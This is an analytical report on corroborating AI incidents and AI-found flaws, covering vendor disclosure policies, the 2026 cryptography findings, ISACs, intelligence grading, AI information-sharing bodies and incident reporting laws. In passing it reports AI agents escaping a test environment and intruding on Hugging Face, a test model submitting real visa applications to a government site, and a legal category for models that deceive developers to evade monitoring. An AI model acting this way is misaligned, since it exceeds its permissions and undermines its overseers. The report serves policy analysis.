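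No vendor can reproduce a single past event, such as 700 agents dividing up an attack over several days. Investigators can only rebuild the situation and see what a model does in it, as AISI did with Mythos 5. That can confirm an explanation of why a model acted as it did, but someone still has to establish from logs that the event took place.

### Which AI problems vendors accept

CVD also needs a vendor willing to receive the report. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for disclosure policies from 264 companies on lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner, checking the companies' websites and the main bug bounty platforms. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%) and collected 168 policy documents from the rest. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI problems explicitly. Two researchers separately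 labelled a sample of 100 passages, and their labels agreed closely.

The policies that discussed AI treated different problems very differently.

| Problem | What it means | How often policies accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copying a model by sending it many queries | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs altered so that a model makes a mistake | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material that a model reads | 71% |
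| Harmful or unsafe outputs | Dangerous or offensive answers | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | Persuading a model to ignore its safety rules | 27% |
| Hallucinations | False statements presented as fact | 17% |

The problems near the top resemble ordinary security flaws, with an attacker, a target and a recognizable loss. Vendors have a practical reason to exclude hallucinations, because every model produces them and a vendor that accepted each report would have time for nothing else. But when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, they found that most real incidents concerned the safety of model outputs. Vendors often won't agree to check such incidents.

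The companies that build the models did better than average. About half of them mentioned AI problems, and only 8% had no way to report a flaw, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Fear of a lawsuit can keep researchers from reporting a flaw. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other policies.

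In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues in security, machine learning, law and policy proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. People who found flaws would use a standard form to record which system they tested, what it did and how to reproduce the behavior. Providers would accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws and protect researchers who acted in good faith. Because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, a shared center would pass each report to every provider it might concern.

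Parts of this now exist. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, the kind of case the shared center was meant to handle. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard legal terms for good-faith AI research. No general center for AI flaws appears to have opened by December 2026.

A shared center would make it easier to judge whether confirmations are independent. If it sent one jailbreak to five providers and three reproduced it, readers would know that the three tests came from the same report but that each provider had tested its own model. Today, three announcements might come from one finder's report or from three unrelated discoveries.

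### A result that outsiders could check

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Companies disclosed two sets of findings within a week, in almost opposite ways. The findings were not AI incidents, because no model caused harm or did anything unauthorized.

On November 16 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices, the geometric structures behind much of the "post-quantum" cryptography meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic published the results on November 30 with proofs that a computer can check line by line. On the same day the outsiders' panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG was a new body of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance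 in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

A machine-checked proof is close to an ideal reproduction, because anyone can run the checker and nobody has to trust Anthropic. However, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about an earlier set of findings, explains that such a proof is only as good as the wording of the theorem. If the theorem does not mean what its authors think it means, everyone who runs the checker will miss the same error, so human experts have to read the statement. An attack that fully breaks a system within hours is much simpler to confirm, since the finder can hand over the program and let others watch it recover secret keys.

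The proof also did not settle whether the attack mattered in practice. According to CIRG, the attack's running time on lattices with a fixed number of components grows roughly like

n^(c × log₂ n)

where n measures the size of each component and c is a constant that this kind of formula leaves open. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the formula gives 2^(64c). With c = 1 that would be 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that large computing projects can reach, at least on ordinary computers. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. If smaller factors are left aside, c must then be at least 16.

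The panel's estimate is corroboration because it adds something that the proof did not contain. CIRG used AI models, which it did not name, to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so errors by the models could have affected the estimate. But the estimate is so far from practical that even a very large error would leave the attack impractical. Before the details came out, Schneier (2026) made the general point in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a publishable result, even a bombshell, is very different from one that breaks real traffic.

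Other parts of the panel's assessment depend on Anthropic's word. CIRG reported that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, but outsiders can't reproduce a failure to find something. To interpret that result, they would need to know how hard the company had looked. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

On December 3, NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and was still confident that the standards are secure. NIST has the expertise to judge, but it was defending its own work and did not describe its method. CIRG's estimate deserves more weight because other cryptographers can reproduce it.

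### A discovery that outsiders could not check

On December 2, in a separate case, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." They saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA had also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. None of the agencies named an affected algorithm.

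Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement. As Anthropic (2026) put it, researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates.

| Organization | What it stated | Where its knowledge came from |
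|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Their own research |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | AI companies had disclosed such discoveries | The companies; the agencies have not described any tests of their own |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is "new" and "valid" | Its US partner, through classified channels |
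| NIST | Its post-quantum standards remain secure | Its assessment of results that Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice work |

Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement does not seem to address the private findings at all. The statement therefore probably should not be counted as another confirmation.

#### Separate discovery

If two competing laboratories found the same mathematical weakness without contact, each finding would be strong evidence for the other, because a proof can go wrong in many ways and two teams would be unlikely to make the same mistake. OpenAI also has little reason to vouch for a false claim by its main rival. But the joint statement does not say that the companies found the same weakness.

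AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. Elliptic curves are the basis of one of the main methods for securing web traffic. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the summary labels the story a rumor.

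It is unclear from the word "reproduced" whether OpenAI knew what Anthropic had found. This makes little difference to whether the claim is true, since a team that knowingly rebuilds a mathematical argument still has to get every step right. It matters much more for judging the danger, because if OpenAI found the weakness without an outside hint, a laboratory in another country could probably do the same soon. The discovery may be much harder to repeat if OpenAI knew where to look. The companies withheld the dates that might help outsiders determine which happened.

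#### Joint publication

OpenAI published the same text as Anthropic with the order of the names reversed, so the two pages are one account. Each company put its reputation behind the whole statement, but because they agreed on the wording, readers can't tell which company checked which claims.

The companies had also consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when." *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described their statement and one issued the same day by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as coordinated. After a week of alarm and a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, everyone involved wanted to calm the public. They may be right that there was no immediate threat, but their agreement should count as one reassurance rather than three independent ones.

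The companies' actions are some evidence that they don't consider the weakness trivial. Both moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will be expensive. But the earlier date also suits their argument that everyone else should hurry.

#### A briefed government

The NSA employs many mathematicians and is probably better able to test such a claim than any other government body. Its call for an immediate change to sensitive networks suggests that it checked the claim, but it has not announced that it reproduced the result.

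Britain's confirmation was more strongly worded. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quoted Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse said the agency had learned of it from its US partner, and that questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA." He did not say whether British experts had worked through the mathematics. If they had, his statement is corroboration from people able to detect an error, but if they had only read an American summary, it just repeats the American claim.

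Reporters could not tell whether the NSA's warning was about Anthropic's published lattice results until Whitehouse told them that the two were "not in the same ballpark." The companies agreed in a statement two days later.

### What outsiders inferred

No algorithm had been named, so specialists looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the undisclosed discovery might be a way to break common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew a similar conclusion. He added that, since the NSA still accepted large RSA keys, AI had probably made no progress against RSA, an older method.

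These two opinions are not independent, because both interpret the same document and Bellovin called Valsorda's reading the best he had seen. The document is also ambiguous. Matishak and Martin noted that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them are currently approved for the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA might have listed them only because they lack that approval.

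Soghoian collected remarks from people who claimed to have inside information, but these were not much clearer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that the common curve P-256 was "broken," a word cryptographers use even for attacks that nobody can yet carry out. Prince's advice differs from Bellovin's inference on RSA, though Prince may only have been recommending caution. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

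Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the lack of detail for a week of increasingly dire speculation. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for Anthropic's 2025 espionage report. A vendor can usually fix a software flaw before publication, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method can't be fixed, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it. That takes years, and publishing the attack would help criminals and foreign intelligence services in the meantime.

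The companies could still give outsiders more evidence. They could let a panel such as CIRG examine the proofs in confidence and publish a short verdict on whether they are correct and how practical the attack is. Each company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its written proof. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the method, but once the proofs became public, anyone could use it to confirm that the company had its proof by the day it posted the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not show that the proof was correct or that the company had worked alone.

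Outside checks may become harder to arrange. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published after the joint statement, reported that the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at significant code-breaking findings. The NSA might also require security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. The story relied on two unnamed sources, and the NSA did not comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to make such decisions, while Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

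Under a first-look rule, the NSA would be the second organization to examine every such discovery and might decide whether a third could examine it. The NSA has the skill to find mistakes, but it also breaks codes, so it can have reason to keep a real weakness secret. In ordinary CVD, a finder can publish when the deadline passes if the vendor stays silent, but a researcher bound by a security clearance could not.

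## Information sharing and analysis centers, and sharing among AI laboratories

Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that a vendor can test, but an attack is a single event, and the first organization to notice one usually wants to know quickly whether others have seen the same attacker. American companies have shared this information since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership organizations that each serve one sector, such as banking, electricity or health care. A presidential directive called for such centers in 1998, and there are now more than two dozen.

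ISAC members regularly search their own records for an attacker's traces, though the public seldom learns what they find. Most outsiders could not do such a search with Anthropic's 2025 espionage report.

### How a center handles a report

Suppose a bank discovers a malicious program that contacts an unfamiliar network address. It sends its ISAC the address, the program's fingerprint, the times of the connections and a short account of what happened. The bank can usually choose to stay anonymous, in which case the center's staff remove its name and anything else that would identify it, such as the names of its internal machines. Analysts compare the report with earlier ones and with material from governments and security firms, then send members an alert. Members search their logs, and some reply that they have seen the same address.

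The alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits how far recipients may pass it on:

- **Red:** only the people taking part in the exchange.
- **Amber:** people in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

Members follow the label by convention, and one that ignores it mainly risks losing the others' trust. The label also limits what the public can learn, because a company that finds matching traces after an alert labeled amber has corroborated the first report but can't announce this without permission. The organizations that received Anthropic's indicators in 2025 may have been in this position.

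A reply to an alert confirms less than it seems to. If one bank warns others that an address is malicious, a second bank may find the address in last month's logs. The alert could not have influenced those logs, but they may show only that the address made contact. The judgment that it is malicious still came from the first bank, and if that judgment was wrong, every reply that relies on it is wrong too.

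If many members reply that they have seen an address, that can be evidence that it is harmless. Suppose an ISAC has 200 members, and each has a 3% chance of having seen the address if it belongs to an attacker and a 10% chance if it belongs to a harmless shared service. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the members' chances as independent.) Exactly six replies would then be about 1,500 times as likely if the address belonged to an attacker, but exactly twenty would be about 40,000 times as likely if it belonged to the harmless service. Analysts therefore need to know how common an address is before they count sightings of it as confirmation.

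### What anonymity hides

A bank that admits a break-in may lose customers or face a lawsuit, so many members would report nothing without anonymity. But an anonymous admission is weaker evidence, because the member risks little by making it. The center's staff still know who submitted each report, and they can question or expel a member that sends in false ones.

More seriously, recipients can't tell whether two anonymous reports are independent. Two banks may forward the same alert from a security firm they both use. As in the earlier worked example, doubt about copying removes most of the second report's value.

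The staff could fix much of this without naming anyone. They could tell members that two reports came from organizations with different security vendors, and that both arrived before the alert went out. This would answer the main questions about whether the reports were independent, while revealing little about the organizations that sent them.

### How data formats record repeat sightings

Much of this exchange is automatic. STIX, the most common format for threat data, has a record called a sighting, which a member attaches to an existing indicator to report that it saw the same thing. The record can include who saw it, when they first and last saw it, how many times, and the underlying data. A high count doesn't mean that many organizations saw it, because a single company could have seen the same address 500 times.

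STIX also lets senders mark a sighting as a summary, meaning that it adds up earlier sightings and is not primary evidence. The mark is meant to prevent people from counting the same observations twice, but it works only if senders use it, because STIX treats a sighting as primary by default.

MISP, a free program that many sharing groups use, lets members easily dispute an indicator by reporting it as a false alarm. It also has a setting that shows the total number of sightings but hides which organizations reported them. This setting makes members more candid, but they can no longer check whether the sightings came from separate sources.

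### Grading the source and the report separately

Military intelligence services have a longer history of labeling reports from people they cannot name. The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed a two-part grade, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe it as widely used in defense and security since the 1940s. NATO uses a version of it.

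| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record and the number on the particular report, since even a good source can pass on a false story and a bad one can be right. The top rating, 1, requires independent confirmation, so a report from a single source can't get it, however trustworthy the source. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, explains that a "B2" rating therefore means nobody has independently confirmed the report.

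On this scale, the public evidence supports a rating of at most 2 for Anthropic's espionage report. The claim that OpenAI's agents were the intruder at Hugging Face deserves a 1, because each company had matching details before they spoke to each other. Irregular's explanation of the fault in its test environment does not deserve a 1, because the several laboratories that repeated it were relying on Irregular.

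Grades 2 to 5 of the code describe how likely a report is to be true, while grade 1 describes how someone checked it. As a result, a report with two mediocre confirmations could outrank one that is almost certainly true but has a single source. The code also includes no procedure for deciding whether sources are independent, which is often the hardest part of grading a report.

Converting the grades to the STIX confidence scale makes this worse. The standard suggests a value of 80 to 100 for grade 1 and 60 to 79 for grade 2. If an analyst enters 90, a recipient can't tell whether the number stands for independent confirmation or one person's strong opinion.

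#### Do analysts use the grades consistently?

Early US Army research found that officers' ratings of sources and reports tended to rise and fall together, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. This counts a source's reputation twice, in both the letter and the number. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019) that the rating criteria were too imprecise. "Usually reliable," for instance, could mean right six times in ten or nine times in ten. They also suggested that so many reports receive a B2 because the grade sounds favorable but leaves the analyst room to have been wrong.

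In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues tested how professional intelligence analysts read the grades. They showed 25 analysts in one experiment and 27 in another every combination of letter and number, and asked for the probability that the information was accurate. When the letter and number conflicted, as in a reliable source with an improbable report, the analysts disagreed more with each other and gave less consistent answers when they saw the same combination again.

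The samples were small, and the analysts saw only grades, not the reports themselves. But mixed grades are the ones that matter most for AI incidents, where a well-informed company often makes a surprising claim. Two readers could draw quite different conclusions from the same "B5", so a sentence naming who checked the claim and what records they used would help them more than the code.

### How often separate sources overlap

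Researchers have found very little overlap in the attacks that different security firms see, so a claim isn't suspicious just because only one firm made it.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Vector Guo Li and colleagues compared 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and eight lists of malicious files from public and commercial suppliers. Most had little in common, even when their suppliers claimed they covered the same kind of threat. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open sources, and found almost no overlap. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%, and an indicator listed by both typically reached the second vendor a month after the first.

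These measurements are several years old and predate attacks run largely by AI agents. The overlap was probably low because each firm sees mainly its own customers' networks and attackers change addresses often, and both are still true. The low overlap does not show that the lists were wrong.

Because overlap is low, finding a second source is much stronger evidence for a claim than failing to find one is against it. Suppose an indicator has a 60% chance of being malicious, and a second vendor would list it 4% of the time if it is and 0.5% of the time if it isn't. The 60% and the 0.5% are invented. The probability that the indicator is malicious rises to 92% if the second vendor lists it and falls to 59% if the vendor doesn't. A match would be weaker evidence if the second vendor copied from the first, and a month's delay leaves plenty of time for copying. If copying led the second vendor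 to list harmless indicators 2% of the time, a match would raise the probability to 75%.

The absence of another victim's report was therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

*Helping hands* (2022), a later study by Bouwman and colleagues, followed a group that required confirmation, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Its more than 4,000 volunteers collected web domains that criminals were using during the pandemic. The coalition automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal, the file- and link-scanning service where ESET found PromptLock. This kept false alarms low, but many of the volunteers' own finds failed the check and never reached the blocklist. At most 3.6% of the domains on the list concerned COVID-19. Existing abuse-detection services already covered 58% of the whole list, compared with 25% of the COVID-19 domains.

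The check thus favored domains that others had already found over the new ones the group was set up to catch. Requiring a second source before recording an AI incident would create the same problem. It would be better to record a single-source claim and label it clearly, as the Admiralty Code does with grades 2 and 3.

Shared records can still contain errors. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence: Does it really help?* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about six million STIX records from ten public sources and found that 19% of those describing attacker groups contained incorrect information. Outsiders also found attribution the hardest part of Anthropic's 2025 report to check, and shared databases may pass on attribution claims without making them more reliable.

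### The arrangements for AI

Several bodies now share information about AI threats in the United States, or plan to.

| Arrangement | Who may take part | What they share | Who checks it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, ordered in July 2025 | Undecided in February 2026 | Threats to AI systems and attacks that use AI | Undecided | News of the plans |
| Gold Eagle, announced in July 2026 | AI developers, infrastructure companies and software projects | Software flaws, mainly ones found by AI | Government and industry engineers, then the vendor | Usually an advisory once there is a fix |
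| ANCHOR-CI, set up in July 2026 | Organizations that CISA approves | Views on threats, weaknesses and possible responses | No set procedure announced | Little, since open-meeting rules do not apply |
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Any AI provider, developer or user | Incidents and weaknesses, voluntarily | CISA and its partners, at their discretion | The playbook and any alerts CISA issues |
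| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Six companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No checking procedure announced | General summaries |

#### The AI-ISAC

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) with the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in February 2026 that the plan for the center was still "a pre-decisional memo" with no timeline. The center does not appear to have opened by December 2026.

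Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to get the design right, so that companies would not feel they needed a parallel body. By then, the Frontier Model Forum had given the largest AI developers such a body for almost a year.

IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, thinks a new center is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. It says the existing centers already discuss AI threats, know their own sectors and exchange information through a national council. It adds that the government can already give them any intelligence it has about AI attacks.

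IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, because a new center could take over some of its work. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks in which criminals use AI against a bank or a hospital, since the victims already belong to their sector's ISAC. The argument is weaker for incidents that begin with a model's own behavior. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, the best evidence about why they did so was in an AI developer's transcripts, which a bank or hospital could not have checked. A center for AI developers could ask all of them at once to search for similar behavior.

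#### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find, rank and fix software flaws. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that developers of open-source models were taking part, though the White House cyber director did not name them.

The Gold Eagle Initiative's scope soon narrowed. A CISA fact sheet of August 14 recast the program as a way to sort reports and remove duplicates, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that qualifying reports then enter VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing system for coordinated disclosure. Another law firm, Steptoe, noted that anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, anonymously if they wish.

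Gold Eagle is the only arrangement here that has promised to check what it receives. The Record reported that a senior White House official said it would make sure flaws "are validated" before engineers ranked and fixed them. But it handles flaws rather than incidents. Another law firm, Wiley Rein, advised in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should keep reporting active incidents through other channels. Gold Eagle could confirm that the flaw in JFrog's software was real, but it is not designed to establish what OpenAI's agents did after escaping through it.

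Removing duplicates can also discard evidence. Merging five reports of one flaw saves engineers time, but five separate discoveries are evidence that attackers can find it too. The merged record would be more useful if it kept the number of finders, the dates, and whether the finders used the same AI model. Five users of one model may have received the same hint from it, which would make their discoveries less independent.

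#### ANCHOR-CI and the playbook

ANCHOR-CI replaces a council where infrastructure companies met with officials until the Department of Homeland Security closed it in March 2025. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four kinds of council, organized by sector, industry, region and problems that affect multiple sectors. CISA will choose the members. Participants will discuss threats and make recommendations, so ANCHOR-CI is better suited to spreading warnings than to checking whether they are correct.

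The old council also operated outside open-meeting rules, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by the former Homeland Security official Kelly Rae Murray, although CyberScoop called the exemption a key difference between the old council and the new arrangement. Murray sees CISA's power to approve the councils, their leaders and their members as the larger change, one that might make companies less candid. That power could also affect independence, because if the same agency chooses who attends, briefs them and collects their views, their agreement may partly reflect the briefing.

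CISA's playbook (2025) is guidance on how companies that develop, provide or adopt AI can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses. A company that follows it sends its report to CISA's analysts, who can compare it with other reports. However, CISA has since lost staff and was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

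#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose information-sharing agreement covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information these companies may exchange: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attackers' network addresses, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

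These companies are well placed to corroborate each other's claims. If Anthropic reports an espionage group's email addresses, OpenAI can look for accounts registered with them, and a match would come from records Anthropic has never seen. But the forum's paper describes no procedure for checking a report or recording a match. It calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements," but gives no examples that outsiders could verify.

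In the Irregular case, all four laboratories that disclosed break-ins were covered by the forum's agreement, yet OpenAI credited its warning to Irregular, the vendor they shared. A vendor's open internet connection does not clearly fall into any of the forum's three categories, even if the models' behavior does. The companies may also have communicated through the forum without disclosing it. Either way, Irregular knew which laboratories used its tests, which the forum had no obvious way of knowing.

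### Legal protection for sharing

Companies hesitate to share information partly because it may later be used against them in a lawsuit. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk for technical information about threats and defenses. A company that shares such information under the Act's terms is protected from liability, and competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. The Act also provides some confidentiality and limits how regulators can use the information.

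The Act shares its initials with the agency CISA, which has added to a political dispute over the Act's renewal. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, with gaps between them. It is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked for a ten-year extension through the annual defense bill. Only the House version of the bill included one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants a long renewal to include limits on the government's contacts with social media companies.

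The changing deadlines have confused even specialists. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives September 2 as the date of the law that set the December deadline. Wiley Rein's alert of September 3 and Faegre Drinker's of September 8 both still gave September 30 as the deadline. If EconoTimes is right, the two law firms agreed on a deadline that Congress had already changed.

The business groups argue that fast sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His view deserves more weight on this point because he also wants the law renewed, and a collapse in sharing would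 have strengthened his case. Still, he was speaking for companies that already shared, and an AI laboratory considering its first report may be more cautious.

Daniel thought the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires but should mention newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by sending it many queries. A laboratory could probably rely on the Act when sharing the trick an agent used to escape a test, since the trick defeats a security control. It is less clear whether the Act protects the agent's written reasoning or an admission that staff ignored an alarm. Other laboratories may most need to compare that information with their own records.

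Similar questions arose about Gold Eagle. On July 29, K&L Gates (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality rules would apply to submissions. On November 12, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Reuters story, the AI task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report AI-powered attacks without fearing legal consequences, but it announced no new protection.

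### When competitors confer before they publish

Private sharing can improve a public report. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance share some of their research with each other before publishing it, which lets rivals catch errors or find the same attacker in their own data. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their records to prove that their investigations were connected.

The danger is that companies also compare their conclusions. One may have considered an incident serious and another trivial, but after a call both may describe it as "limited." The public then sees matching judgments and can't tell that the companies first disagreed. The similar wording in OpenAI's and Irregular's statements makes this a practical concern, although it does not prove that they agreed on what to say.

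Legal protection does not remove this risk. The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange threat information and help each other investigate, but it was not meant to keep their public statements independent. The Frontier Model Forum's rules may do slightly more, because the permitted uses of shared information do not include editing a press release. They do not include public confirmation either, so a laboratory that learned through the forum that a rival's disputed report was correct might need permission to tell anyone.

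Organizations could still benefit from comparing records if each sent the center a dated summary of its findings before seeing anyone else's. The summary would include how serious the organization thought the incident was. The center could then publish a count, such as "three members reported this before our alert and eleven afterward," without naming the members or revealing their data. If a laboratory later changed its assessment, it could explain what new evidence had persuaded it.

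## Reporting laws and public incident databases

Sharing through ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary. Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, and public databases record incidents whether or not the developer wants them to. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report.

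A report that a company files with a government authority is at first another copy of the company's account. It can lead to a second source if the authority examines the company's logs, questions other witnesses, or hears separately from someone with different evidence.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which in practice means the most capable ones. A code of practice explains how to comply and sets deadlines. Most large developers have signed it, but Meta has refused. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is State Senate bill *S. 8828*, defines a reportable incident in the same words as SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein.

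| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Same as California |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Same as California |
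| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Who else may report | Companies that build on the model can complain, and a scientific panel can send alerts | Any member of the public; employees have a separate channel | Any member of the public |
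| Can the authority obtain records? | Yes; it can also test the model and appoint outside experts | The reporting section gives no such power | The reporting section gives none, but a new state office can write rules that require more information after an incident |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish individual reports | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 |

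The United States has no comparable federal law. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

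The announcement followed a disclosure by Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself told the government, and the department said its systems were never compromised. In a case like this, even a simple duty to notify can produce a second source, because the authority being notified is also the affected organization and has its own records.

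### The Hugging Face intrusion under these laws

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told a hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examines the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

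Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about the test was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They expected the condition requiring a greater risk of catastrophe to be the hardest to satisfy.

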